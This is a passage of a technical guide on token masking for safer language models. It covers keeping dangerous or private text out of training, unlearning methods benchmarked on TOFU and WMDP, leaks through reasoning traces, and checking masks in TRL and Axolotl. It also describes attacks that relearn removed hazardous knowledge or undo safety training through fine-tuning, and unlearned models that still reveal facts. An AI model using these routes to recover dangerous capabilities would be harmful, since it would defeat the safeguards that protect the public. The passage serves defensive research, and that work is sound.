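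Medical and toxic text also differ in how much of each a model must read to recognise it. In the medical experiment, probes on the filtered models distinguished medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as probes on the unfiltered model, and the gap closed as the models grew. A model can therefore recognise a question as medical, and learn to refuse it, without having read much medicine. For toxicity, harmless Reddit text did not teach a model to recognise it as well as toxic text did.

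Neither group ran the other's test. Wang and colleagues did not measure how quickly fine-tuning could teach the masked model to write toxic text. That speed matters for toxicity too if the weights are public, although the ability to write toxic text is already common.

With all these methods, a user can still paste the missing information into the prompt, and a model that reasons well may be able to use it. A masked model might be better at this than one trained with the dangerous text removed, because masking trains it to use that text as context. No experiment here tests this.

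### Restricting which weights learn

A developer can also let the model learn the dangerous text in full, confine what it learns to one part of the network, and delete that part afterwards. Let θⱼ be one of the model's parameters and ℓₜ the loss on token t. With plain gradient descent, the update to θⱼ is proportional to

− Σₜ mₜⱼ · ∂ℓₜ/∂θⱼ

A loss mask gives mₜⱼ the same value for every parameter, so a masked token's own loss updates no parameters. A gradient mask can set mₜⱼ to 1 for some parameters and 0 for others. The token still counts in the loss, but its loss updates only the parameters where mₜⱼ is 1.

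Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the general method in *Gradient Routing*. Their version blocks gradients in chosen parts of the network without changing the model's predictions or the loss. In a model of 0.7 billion parameters, they sent the gradients for 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting those units damaged the whole model, so they repaired it with 32 steps of training on ordinary text. After they retrained it on two virology examples, its loss on virology text was still 0.18 above the original, compared with 0.03 on general text.

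Leaving the 20 words out of the measurement barely changed the virology figure, which was then 0.17. The method had therefore confined more than the words themselves, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the chosen units have become useful for virology, they also help predict related unlabelled text, which leaves the other weights less to learn from it. The researchers caution that the balance between removing a subject and preserving the rest is sensitive to the settings.

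In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a variant called selective gradient masking, which blocks updates to the parameters directly. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and chose biology as the subject to remove. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units for biology.

| Article's label | Reserved weights while the model reads | Weights that learn |
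|---|---|---|
| Biology | Active | Only the reserved ones |
| Confidently not biology | Set to zero | All the others |
| None | Active | All |

After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved weights to zero. The model then needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, compared with 13 million for a model treated with RMU and 85 million for one trained without the biology articles. The method also made the model slightly worse on general subjects, equivalent to losing about 5% of the training compute.

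Dropping documents beat RMU by a factor of 6.5 in this study but only 1.5 in Rathi and Radford's, which shows how much the result of a relearning test depends on its set-up.

Selective gradient masking has its clearest advantage when the labels miss some of the text to be removed. The researchers trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. A filter would have let the model learn from all of those tokens. With gradient masking, the model knew only as much Spanish after deletion as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it. Token filtering is much more sensitive to labelling errors. Rathi and Radford found that even a small rise in the error rate made it far less effective, although a stricter threshold could compensate in larger models.

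With a loss mask, a model can still learn from dangerous tokens in context when it is trained to predict harmless tokens that draw on them. This method also confines that learning to the reserved weights, because every token in a labelled article updates only those weights. Harmless knowledge in the same article therefore ends up there too. The evidence comes from small models and loss measurements, and does not show whether a large model would lose a dangerous skill.

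*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many subnetworks called experts. In this method, dangerous text trains only a removable set of experts, while general text trains the original ones with the removable set switched off. The parts that choose the experts learn from both kinds of text, and the rest of the model stays frozen. The training is meant to ensure that dangerous knowledge decays in the original experts and builds up in the removable ones.

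Before deletion, a model trained with selective gradient masking still has its full knowledge, so a developer could give that version to trusted researchers and the reduced one to everyone else. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) keeps both behaviours in one set of weights. The researchers mark hazardous sentences with a special token, then train the model to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and refuse them when it is absent. This cut accuracy on hazardous questions by over 75% and kept about 90% of the model's competence in neighbouring subjects. Like the quarantine token, the marker controls access to knowledge that is still in the model, and the researchers do not claim that it protects a model whose weights are public.

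### Random masking against memorisation

Sometimes a developer accepts a text's content but wants to prevent the model from reciting it. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans et al., 2024) leaves a fraction of tokens out of the loss, regardless of their content. A fixed rule based on the preceding words picks the tokens, so the same ones are left out each time a passage appears, and the model never trains on them. If the tokens were chosen at random each time, the model would soon have trained on every token in the passage.

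Suppose the mask drops one token in three. Let p be the probability of reproducing a token the model has memorised and q the probability of guessing a masked one. The model then reproduces n tokens in a row with probability

p^(2n/3) · q^(n/3)

With p = 0.999 and q = 0.95, the model recites a 16-token passage 75% of the time, compared with 98% under the ordinary loss. For a 256-token passage, the rates are about 1% and 77%. The small chance of error at each masked token compounds with length, so the method prevents recitation of long passages much better than short ones.

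*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports a test of masking 2% of tokens in training models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. After 128 exposures to a passage, an 8B model trained with the ordinary loss usually reproduced it almost exactly, with an overlap score above 0.95 out of 1. With the mask, scores stayed below 0.4, and performance on other tasks did not suffer.

Short secrets need a more precise mask. In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) mask spans of text that a public reference model predicts poorly, assuming that the public model was never trained on the private values. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on coding conversations in which 100 invented values, such as account numbers, each appeared 100 times. An attacker given the first three quarters of a value could approximately recover the rest for 66% of values without a mask and 2% with the strictest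 mask.

Masking the same number of tokens at random left the figure between 66% and 80%. Each value appeared 100 times, so random masking probably still left every part of it in the loss many times. The goldfish method lowered the figure but reduced coding performance substantially. Random masking worked better against personal coding habits, such as unnecessary brackets. It cut the share of tasks that showed them from 24% to 8.5%, while Tyagi and colleagues' targeted mask cut it to 1.3%.

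The goldfish mask leaves most of each passage in the loss, so the model still learns the dangerous knowledge in the text, though not its exact wording.

### Matching the method to the text

A developer can treat different parts of a corpus differently, for example by masking toxic sentences and removing instructions for making a pathogen.

| Aim | Method to try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise toxic text but rarely write it | Loss mask | Wang and colleagues, at 1 billion parameters |
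| Keep technical knowledge out of a model with public weights | Token removal; also test gradient ascent on the removed text | Rathi and Radford; Glarou and Jaggi |
| The same, when many dangerous documents lack labels | Selective gradient masking | Shilov and colleagues, in small models |
| Give dual-use knowledge only to trusted users | Two versions from selective gradient masking, or marked sentences with private weights | Proposed by Shilov and colleagues; tested by Lee, Han and Yun |
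| Avoid leaking short private values | Loss mask on those values | Tyagi and colleagues |
| Avoid reciting long passages | Goldfish mask | Hans and colleagues; *Positional Fragility in LLMs* |

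## Which tokens to penalise when making a model forget

Masking during pretraining works only before a model has learned the material. After that, a developer needs unlearning, which makes tokens with a mask weight of 1 less likely and does not penalise tokens with a weight of 0. The mask must cover enough tokens to remove the fact, but covering too many also damages the model's handling of the ordinary language around it.

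A standard objective adds a forget term to a retain term:

L = Σ_F wₜ log pₜ − Σ_R log pₜ

F is the scored part of the forget set, R is the scored part of the retain set, and pₜ is the probability the model assigns to token t given the preceding text. The method is called gradient ascent because the forget term is the usual loss with its sign reversed.

Gradient ascent pushes a token's logit down with the same strength that ordinary training pushes it up, 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The push therefore grows as the token becomes less likely, from 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 to 0.99 at a probability of 0.01, and it never stops because log p has no lower limit. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the damage. After gradient ascent, a model still placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris, but then repeated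 the word "work" over and over.

Other forget losses limit the push.

| Forget loss | What it pushes towards | When the push ends |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, log p | A probability of zero | Never |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | An answer less likely than under the original model | It fades as the answer becomes less likely |
| Saturated ascent, p^β log p | A probability of e^(−1/β) | At that probability |
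| Maximum entropy | Equal probability for every token in the vocabulary | When all are equal |
| "I don't know" training | A refusal | When the model predicts the refusal |

NPO multiplies the gradient by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is the probability of the whole answer divided by its probability under the original model. With β = 0.1, this multiplier falls only from 1 to 0.18 by the time the answer has become ten billion times less likely. By contrast, saturated ascent with β = 0.2 stops once the probability falls to 0.7%.

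The maximum-entropy loss on one token is log K − H, where K is the size of the vocabulary and H is the entropy (the spread) of the model's prediction. This loss doesn't depend on which token actually comes next, so the mask sets the positions where the model should become uncertain rather than the words it should avoid.

### What each mask penalises

The usual benchmark for these methods is TOFU, the data on invented authors that the SLUNG experiment used. Maini and colleagues introduced it in 2024, with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors while remembering the rest. They also test its knowledge of real authors and general facts.

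One question is "In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born?" The reply is "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait."

| Tokens scored | Words penalised | What gradient ascent makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 19 | Asking such a question, and everything below |
| Answer only | 9 | Repeating the author's name, the phrase "was born in", and the place |
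| Fact only | 3 | "Kuwait City, Kuwait" after "was born in" |

Even the narrowest mask covers more than it should. Anyone who has read "Kuwait City" can predict the final "Kuwait" without knowing anything about the author, so penalising it trains the model against the fact that Kuwait City is in Kuwait. Most of the private information is in the first "Kuwait", and a reader can guess some of that from the author's surname.

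A fact-only mask also leaves the rest of the sentence intact, so the model can still write that the author was born in some city, and it may invent the city. A model that never knew the fact behaves much like this. Yuan, Pang and colleagues trained a comparison model on data that left out the authors to be forgotten, and GPT-4o judged 74% of its answers about them to be hallucinations. Those answers still had an average score of 0.41 against the true ones on ROUGE, which measures shared wording from 0 to 1. An overlap near zero is therefore a sign of refusal or gibberish rather than of a model that never saw the data.

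### Masking the question

Most work on TOFU masks the question in the forget loss, following the convention of instruction tuning. Yuan, Pang and colleagues instead use a maximum-entropy method that includes both the question and the answer in the forget loss, and add ordinary training on the retained answers. When they masked the question, performance on the retain set became less stable for all three sizes of forget set.

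They plot this comparison but don't state how large the difference was. With the question scored, the model's overall utility was 0.73, 0.75 and 0.74 out of 1 after forgetting 2, 10 and 20 authors, and its forgetting score was 0.92, 0.93 and 0.95. Gradient ascent with the question masked had utilities of 0.67, 0.00 and 0.56, but it uses a different loss, so the gap is weak evidence of the mask's effect.

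They don't test why masking the question made a difference. One possible explanation is that the masked run may average the loss over the answer tokens alone, which would make the push on each answer word in the example above about twice as strong. Another of their experiments makes this less likely. When they varied the strength of the forget term, utility barely changed, apart from a slight fall with two authors at very high strength.

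Shared question forms are another possible explanation. TOFU contains nearly identical questions about the birthplaces of many authors. If the forget loss covers only the answer, the model can reduce it by becoming uncertain after any question of that form, including questions about authors it should remember. If the loss also covers the question, the model can reduce it in other ways, such as by becoming uncertain about how questions are worded. Tests that score only answers would not detect that change.

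Indirect evidence suggests that forgetting spreads to questions with a similar form. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) cites earlier work in which unlearning most affected questions with the same syntax. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds that performance on retained examples drops more when the model represents them similarly to the forget set. When Yuan, Pang and colleagues tested making a model forget real people, gradient ascent cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the short questions of TriviaQA from 51% to 7%, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 64% to 59%. They suspect that TriviaQA accuracy fell so far because the test's format resembles that of the forget set. Their own method, with the question scored, kept TriviaQA accuracy at 49%.

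None of these experiments varies only the mask. A direct test would keep the weight of each answer token fixed, run the method with and without the question in the loss, and group the retained questions by form. If shared question forms are the cause, masking should do the most harm to retained questions that resemble the forgotten ones, and paraphrasing the forget set beforehand should narrow the gap.

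Until someone runs that test, the result is a reason to try both masks with a maximum-entropy loss. It does not apply to gradient ascent, where including the question in the loss would lower the log-probability of ordinary question words without limit.

### Learning which tokens to penalise

*Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) identifies the tokens during training, by testing whether suppressing them conflicts with the retain set. If the model can stop predicting a token without getting worse on the retain set, the token is probably specific to the forgotten fact. Suppressing the tokens in "was born in" would harm performance on the retain set, which marks them as part of the language the model needs.

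Their method, ATWU, gives each token the weight

wₜ = σ(v · hₜ)

where hₜ is the model's hidden state for the token, v is a learned list of numbers, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Every weight starts at one half. Training then alternates between updating the model with v fixed and updating v with the model fixed. Extra terms push each weight towards 0 or 1 and hold the average near a chosen budget, so that the method cannot simply select everything or nothing.

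The retain loss affects the token weights v only indirectly. It keeps the probability of "was born in" high while the forget loss lowers the probability of "Kuwait". Raising a token's weight reduces the total loss more when the token's probability has already fallen, so training gives more weight to the tokens whose probability the retain loss did not keep high.

The researchers tested ATWU by trying to make Llama 3.1 8B forget 20 authors from TOFU. A judge model scored answers to several rewordings of each question, and only the worst-case score counted. The table shows how far this score fell from the original model's on forgotten and retained questions, and how often a judge preferred the new model's general answers to the original's.

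| Method | Fall on forgotten questions | Fall on retained questions | General answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 48.0% | 5.0% | 48.5% |
| Saturated ascent, no token selection | 66.8% | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| RMU | 87.2% | 1.3% | 50.5% |
| JensUn, which changes both losses | 98.0% | 9.6% | 11.0% |
| ATWU | 95.2% | 3.5% | 58.0% |

ATWU made the model forget almost as much as JensUn did, without ruining its general answers. RMU, an older method that scrambles hidden states, harmed the model's answers to retained questions less than ATWU did and needed no token weights. Yüce and colleagues found RMU much stronger than earlier papers had, because they tuned its settings as carefully as those of their own method.

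It was harder to make models forget real people without losing other knowledge. On RWKU, a benchmark about public figures, ATWU cut the score on questions the model was meant to forget by 81.4%, but it also cut the score on questions it was meant to retain by 22.7%. Saturated ascent with no token selection did slightly worse on both, with cuts of 78.0% and 26.1%. Each result comes from a single run.

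A further experiment on a 1B model varied the token weights and the loss separately. Each score below is the drop on forgotten questions minus the drop on retained ones.

| How the tokens were chosen | Gradient ascent | Saturated ascent |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | 41.5 |
| ATWU's learned weights | 27.2 | 58.5 |
| Labels marking the facts | 39.5 | 86.2 |

Even with labels marking the facts, gradient ascent scored slightly lower than a saturated loss applied to every token. Adding the same labels to the saturated loss more than doubled its score. A developer should therefore choose a loss that saturates before working on the mask. ATWU's full version, which also puts the learned weight into the exponent of the saturated loss, scored 78.1.

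The learned weights were only moderately accurate. When a fact token was compared with another token from the same example, the weights ranked the fact token higher about 75% of the time. Two simpler methods, selecting nouns and using the entropy of the model's predictions, did so 67% to 68% of the time. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) bases its method on entropy and applies the weights only to the answer.

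### Comparing predictions with and without the knowledge

TOSS and TAME found harmful tokens by comparing two models' predictions. Unlearning methods can choose tokens to penalise in the same way, by comparing a model trained on the forget set with one trained on the retain set. Yüce and colleagues found that this identified fact tokens less accurately than selecting nouns did. With gradient ascent as the loss, it scored 27.2 on the measure used in the table above.

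Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, describe their method as comparing predictions with and without access to the forget set. In practice it uses one model and changes the input:

1. Record the log-probability of each answer token after the original question.
2. Hide every noun in the question and record the log-probabilities again.
3. Give the size of the change a weight of 0.7 and the entropy of the original prediction a weight of 0.3, after rescaling both.
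4. Penalise the top 20% of tokens in each example and leave the rest out of the forget loss.

The comparison measures how much a token depends on the question's nouns, which is not quite the same as how much the token reveals. In the birthplace example, hiding the nouns removes the author's name from the question, so the model can no longer copy "Basil" into the answer, and "Basil" should get a high score. But by the time the model reaches "Kuwait", the name has already appeared in the answer, so hiding the nouns may hardly change the prediction. The method could therefore penalise the copied name but not the birthplace.

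It still improved results on TOFU. The table gives extraction strength, which measures how much of an answer Llama 2 7B could reproduce word for word from the answer's opening.

| Method | Retained answers | Forgotten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Gradient ascent, all tokens | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Gradient ascent, top 20% | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| NPO, all tokens | 0.47 | 0.21 |
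| NPO, top 20% | 0.66 | 0.08 |

The gains were smaller on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. For Qwen3 8B with NPO, selecting tokens lowered accuracy from 42.6% to 40.8% on the biology questions and from 28.0% to 25.4% on the cybersecurity questions. The model's MMLU score was 66.3% before unlearning, and fell to 61.6% with selection and 57.1% without. The main benefit was less damage to other knowledge, and the model retained a good deal of the biology.

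Extraction strength may also overstate how well a method works if it only suppresses the original wording. Yüce and colleagues tested a noun-based method that nearly matched ATWU on this measure. The gap between retained and forgotten answers was 0.712 for the noun-based method and 0.717 for ATWU. But when a judge scored answers to reworded questions, the noun-based method got 35.4 and ATWU got 78.1.

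An outside model can choose the tokens instead. In *OBLIVIATE* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o lists the names, places and events to remove, and training pushes the probability of those vocabulary entries towards zero at every position in the forget documents. On the Harry Potter books, accuracy on four-choice questions fell from 37.6% to 25.8%, about chance, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 46.4% to 45.6%. The method relies on two other losses to keep the model fluent, so the choice of tokens accounts for only part of that result. It also requires showing the private text to another model, which a deletion request may not allow.

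### Forgetting the fact or learning a new response

When the question is masked, the forget term lowers log p(y | x), the log-probability of the answer given the question. A model can achieve this by forgetting the fact or by learning to respond differently to that question.

Training a model to answer "I don't know" can make it refuse while leaving its predictions of the true answer largely unchanged. Yuan, Pang and colleagues used this method to make a model forget two TOFU authors, with an added loss to protect other answers. The model's replies then had an overlap of 0.01 with the true answers. But when the researchers supplied the true answer token by token, the model still gave each next token an average probability of 0.72, compared with 0.004 after maximum-entropy training. Some of the 0.72 comes from grammar and from names repeated from the question, so it does not prove that the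 facts survived.

Relearning tests check whether forgotten facts return when the unlearned model is fine-tuned on harmless data. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made Llama 2 7B forget ten TOFU authors, then tested whether it could give their full names. They compared fine-tuning on other questions about the forgotten authors, such as their birthplaces, with fine-tuning on questions that asked for the full names of different authors.

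Training on the questions about different authors restored the forgotten names more effectively than training on the other set, with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on those questions brought names back, while many updates on the other set brought back none, even though only the other set contains the forgotten names. The names must still have been in the model's parameters, and the unlearning had suppressed answers to a particular form of question.

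That fits the shared-form explanation for the question-masking result, although the experiment did not vary the mask. It also suggests a remedy that doesn't require changing the mask, which is to paraphrase the forget questions into many forms before unlearning. When the researchers did this, the model forgot faster, kept more of its other abilities, and recovered less of the forgotten material after harmless fine-tuning.

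Token selection might make relearning easier, because it leaves most of each example untouched. Wu and Zhou mention this risk but do not test for it. Testing ATWU on paraphrases gives stronger evidence of forgetting than testing it on the original wording, but does not show how the model would respond to further fine-tuning.

### When the trace still states the fact

A reasoning model can leave a fact out of its answer but still state it in its trace, so the forget mask can cover the answer, the trace or both. Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) tested all three options in *R-TOFU*. They added reasoning traces to the TOFU data, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on it, and then applied gradient ascent. Each pair of figures in the table shows the results for forgetting 2 and 20 authors, on scales from 0 to 1 where higher is better.

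| Tokens scored | Other abilities | Forgetting in answers | Forgetting in traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.38 / 0.34 | 0.43 / 0.34 |
| Answer only | 0.65 / 0.61 | 0.37 / 0.58 | 0.18 / 0.13 |
| Trace only | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.57 / 0.33 | 0.46 / 0.31 |

Computing the loss only on the answer left most of the facts in the trace. The gap between answer and trace was even wider when the researchers trained the model to answer "I don't know" after its original trace, with the trace masked from the loss. When the model was trained this way to forget two authors, its forgetting score was 0.92 in the answers and 0.08 in the traces.

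Yoon, Jeung and No recommend scoring only the trace, which had the best average across the three measures and kept the most general ability. When the model had to forget two authors, this method also removed the most from the answers. But when it had to forget 20, trace-only scoring removed much less from the answers than answer-only scoring did, and the averages were close (0.45 and 0.44). Whether to follow the recommendation therefore depends on how much a developer values each measure.

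Penalising only the reasoning trace looks less effective in a later test. In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) argue that R-TOFU's original measures can mislead, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the answers instead. After trace-only gradient ascent on two authors, only 37.5% of answers about them were free of the facts the model was meant to forget. With 20 authors, the figure was 19.0%, and about 95% of the answers without those facts contained invented details.

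More forceful methods can destroy the model's reasoning. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) introduces R²MU, which scrambles the model's hidden states while it reasons about the subject to be forgotten. In Maccoby and Wang's test, R²MU removed the facts from every answer, which would earn it a perfect score if only forgetting were measured, but at least 95% of the responses that passed were incoherent.

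Maccoby and Wang's own method does not change the model's parameters. A classifier reads the trace sentence by sentence, cuts it off at the first leak, and inserts a learned signal that steers the model to a refusal. The method stopped every leak in the answers, even on indirect questions it had not been trained on. Like the marker in *Mark, Don't Erase*, it leaves the knowledge in the model, so it does not protect that knowledge if the weights are public.

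A model trained to forget a fact can reveal it again when it skips its reasoning trace. Yoon, Jeung and No trained a model to say "I don't know" in both its trace and its answer. By the fourth pass through the data, it seemed to have forgotten everything, but when they forced it to skip its reasoning, its answers again overlapped heavily with the ones it was meant to forget. The training had tied the refusal to the usual context, which included a trace.

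A reasoning trace that states the fact does not prove that the model's parameters hold it. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) taught a 7B reasoning model about 60 invented authors, each with a distinctive phrase. They then applied NPO to the answers only and prompted the model with the first six tokens of each phrase. The full phrase appeared in 60% of answers, down from 100%, and in 83% of traces.

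The natural reading, that the trace reveals knowledge the answer hides, does not fully explain what happened when the researchers replaced the trace. With a short neutral sentence in its place, the phrase appeared in only 37% of answers, and with an empty trace, in 20%. This suggests that the answers had disclosed the phrase partly because the trace had just stated it. In a second training run, the same replacements raised the figure to between 98% and 100%, so the mask had produced a model that hid the phrase only after its usual trace.

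## How to check a mask and measure its effect

These results all depend on the training software having applied the mask the researchers intended. A wrong mask rarely stops a training run. The loss still falls and the model still writes fluent replies, so a developer has to check the labels to find the error.

Many mistakes begin with the chat template, a short program that turns a list of messages into one text with markers between the turns. In a February 2026 post reproduced on enggist, Netflix engineers wrote that Hugging Face's templates "don't specify what to train on versus ignore". Netflix's pipeline therefore sets the mask explicitly, and only the assistant's tokens count toward the loss.

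### What the libraries do by default

The table compares two widely used tools, TRL (the Hugging Face library that contains the SFT Trainer) and Axolotl (an open-source fine-tuning framework). The TRL settings come from version 1.12, and the Axolotl settings from its 2025 and 2026 documentation. Option names change, so developers should check them against the version they have installed.

| Library and data format | What the loss covers by default | Setting that changes it |
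|---|---|---|
| TRL, list of chat messages | Every token, prompts included | `assistant_only_loss=True` |
| TRL, prompt and completion | The completion | `completion_only_loss=False` |
| TRL, text already split into tokens | Every token, unless the data has its own labels | A `labels` column, with −100 for weight 0 |
| Axolotl, list of chat messages | Assistant turns and their end tokens | `roles_to_train` and `train_on_eos` |
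| Axolotl, hand-marked segments | Segments marked true | `label` on each segment |

The first and fourth rows can describe the same file. A developer who moves a refusal dataset from Axolotl to TRL and keeps the default settings will start training the model to write harmful requests.

TRL's assistant-only setting works only if the template marks which text the assistant generates. TRL now patches the templates of known model families, such as Qwen3, but developers have to check others themselves. A forum answer in *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True* recommends converting the data to prompts and completions instead, because the loss then begins where the completion does. In longer conversations, however, assistant turns that end up in the prompt no longer count toward the loss, and any tool output in the completion does count unless the developer also turns on the assistant-only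 setting.

Several masks from earlier sections, such as those that put weight 0 on a harmful prefix or an empty reasoning block, need finer control. In TRL, a developer can supply the labels directly. Axolotl's *Config Reference* describes a flag for each message and a way to mark ranges of characters within a message. A token can straddle the edge of a range, so the developer needs to check the tokens on either side of each edge.

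Defaults also differ between training methods. ORPO, which adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss, computes the SFT part over the prompt as well as the completion. According to *Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)*, from the documentation of the training library Tunix, this is the default in Tunix, TRL and the original ORPO code. The setting is best turned off when the prompts contain harmful requests.

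### Checks before training

Axolotl's preprocessing command has a debug option that prints each token with its label and its number in the vocabulary. Axolotl's *Dataset Formats* shows the output for a short chat in which the assistant offers help and then adds 3 and 5. Counting the labels by segment gives this result:

| Segment | Tokens | Tokens in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| User turns, with their markers | 19 | 0 |
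| Markers that open the assistant's turns | 6 | 0 |
| Text of the two replies | 12 | 12 |
| End-of-turn tokens after the replies | 2 | 2 |
| Line breaks after those tokens | 2 | 0 |

With a library that has no such option, a developer can take a batch from the trainer, keep the tokens whose label is not −100 and turn them back into text. hamel.dev's *Template-free axolotl* does something similar with a three-column table of tokens, labels and numbers. The checks are easiest in this order:

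1. Read the text that counts toward the loss, in about ten examples of each kind in the dataset (refusals, recovery examples, tool use, ordinary chat). It should contain nothing that the model should never write.

2. Count the scored tokens in each segment across the whole dataset. A share near 100% means that the prompts are in the loss, and a share near zero means that replies are missing.

3. Confirm that the end-of-turn token after each reply has weight 1. Some base models have a default end token that differs from the one in the chat template. Hugging Face's example is Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the developer has to name the template's token in the settings. TRL also uses the end token as padding if the tokeniser has no padding token. A custom script that masks every copy of the padding token would then mask the real end tokens too, so it should find padding by position.

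4. In chats with several turns, compare the number of assistant messages with the number of separate stretches of scored text. Axolotl prints a warning when it cannot find where a turn starts or ends. An older configuration in Axolotl's *Dataset-Formats*, which leaves the masking fields empty, trains on the last message only. If the assistant refuses a request and then helps with a harmless follow-up, that configuration drops the refusal from the loss.

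5. Look at the longest examples after truncation. TRL cuts every sequence at 1,024 tokens by default and keeps the start. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 50-token refusal, only 24 tokens of the refusal survive, and the end token is gone. With a 100-token request and a 1,200-token reasoning trace, the model trains on an unfinished trace and never sees the refusal. Packing can do similar damage, because one of TRL's packing modes cuts examples in the middle and can separate a refusal from its request.

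6. Count the examples with no scored tokens. They teach the model nothing, and a batch made up entirely of them has an undefined average loss of 0 divided by 0.

7. Run a few examples through the tokeniser that will serve the finished model and compare the token numbers. sysdesign-wiki's *Scaling LLM Post-Training at Netflix* (2026) reports that small differences in templates and special tokens gave Netflix different token boundaries, which later showed up as unexplained drops in quality.

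A developer should run these checks on the batches that reach the model, because code that runs after preprocessing can replace a correct mask. In *feat*, a code change that Axolotl merged in May 2026, thad0ctor (2026) describes such a fault in training on images and text. Axolotl computed the right labels during preprocessing, then discarded them when it split the messages into tokens again to assemble each batch. The function that should have rebuilt the mask returned the labels unchanged, so Axolotl trained every image-and-text model except Gemma 3n on the full sequence, whatever the settings were. A printout of the preprocessed data would still have looked correct.

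After the fix, a test run on Gemma 4 computed loss on 13,945 of 59,664 tokens (23%), which is plausible for data that is mostly user content. Axolotl's *A Free and Open Source LLM Fine-tuning Framework* lists the fix under June 2026, so older experiments with these models may have used full-sequence loss without the researchers knowing.

In the merged code, Axolotl still trains on all the text for some models, including InternVL and SmolVLM2, unless the developer supplies the turn markers, though it now prints a warning. When an image-and-text run combines several datasets, the first dataset's mask settings apply to all of them, so a developer can't use one mask for harmful requests and another for ordinary chats.

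### Signs of a wrong mask in a trained model

Some faults show up only after training. Each sign below also has harmless explanations, so it is a reason to print the labels rather than proof of a fault.

| Sign | Likely fault in the mask | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model ends its reply and writes the user's next turn | End token outside the loss, or user turns inside it | The serving program does not stop at the end token |
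| The model never stops | End token masked, cut off or different from the template's | Wrong stop settings |
| The model recites its system message | System message in the loss | Training replies that quote the message |
| The model strongly expects certain words from the user | User turns in the loss | Prompts that were easy to predict before training |
| The model refuses less often early in a chat | Only the last assistant turn in the loss | Few early refusals in the data |
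| Training changes nothing | Every token masked | A learning rate that is too low |

Sampling user turns is a quick test for the first and fourth signs. The developer gives the model the system message and the marker that opens a user turn, then lets it write 100 user messages. This requires raw text completion, because a chat interface normally adds the assistant's marker. The test would also have caught the mistake that one researcher found with an interpretability tool.

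Pretrained models can already write plausible questions, so it helps to compare the fine-tuned model's messages with those from the same model before fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned model's messages match the training prompts much more closely in subject and wording, the prompts were probably in the loss. If refusal training included the prompts in the loss, many of the messages should be harmful requests.

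Measuring the loss on unseen prompts from the same source is a more sensitive test. Training on prompts should lower this loss, while Chatterjee and colleagues' results suggest that completion-only training raises it.

A developer can also plant an invented phrase in some of the training prompts and look for it in the sampled user turns, much as Kosireddy and Lucas did with their email signature. Finding no copies in 100 samples doesn't prove that the model never writes the phrase. If the model wrote it in 3% of samples, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none in 100, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

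### Designing a fair comparison

To compare two masks, a developer should change only the mask between runs and keep the starting model, examples, order, random seeds, number of steps, learning rate and truncation the same. The developer should also report the averaging rule. A third run that uses the narrow mask but divides the loss by the wide mask's denominator can show whether step size explains the difference between the first two.

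If one mask selects particular harmful tokens, the comparison also needs the loss-matched control that Masud and Parvez left to future work.

Training logs are not enough to compare two models trained with different masks, because TRL computes the logged loss, entropy and token accuracy only over unmasked tokens. The comparison requires evaluating both models on the same held-out examples with the same labels.

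| Measure | What to test |
|---|---|
| Loss by segment | Separate averages for system messages, requests, harmful prefixes, traces, replies and end tokens |
| Trained kinds of request | New harmful requests on the subjects in the training data |
| New kinds of request | Other subjects, jailbreaks, and harmful openings that are longer or come later than in training |
| Needless refusals | Harmless requests with alarming words, as in XSTest |
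| Further fine-tuning | Attack success after the same extra training on harmless data and, separately, on a few harmful examples |

Comparing loss by segment can reveal a difference that the behavioural tests miss. For example, two models might refuse equally often after a harmful prefix, but the one trained with the prefix in the loss might predict such prefixes much better. That model would have learned both to write harmful openings and to recover from them, so an attack that prevents the recovery would be more dangerous against it.

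For the last row, the developer should test every few steps during the extra training as well as at the end. Harmful fine-tuning undid most of the safety training in Qi and colleagues' model within a few steps, so two masks could give the same result at the end even if one's protection lasted longer.

A developer who tries many masks should use one set of test prompts to choose among them and another to measure the chosen mask's performance. Otherwise the chosen mask's score will be partly due to luck.

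### How many samples a comparison needs

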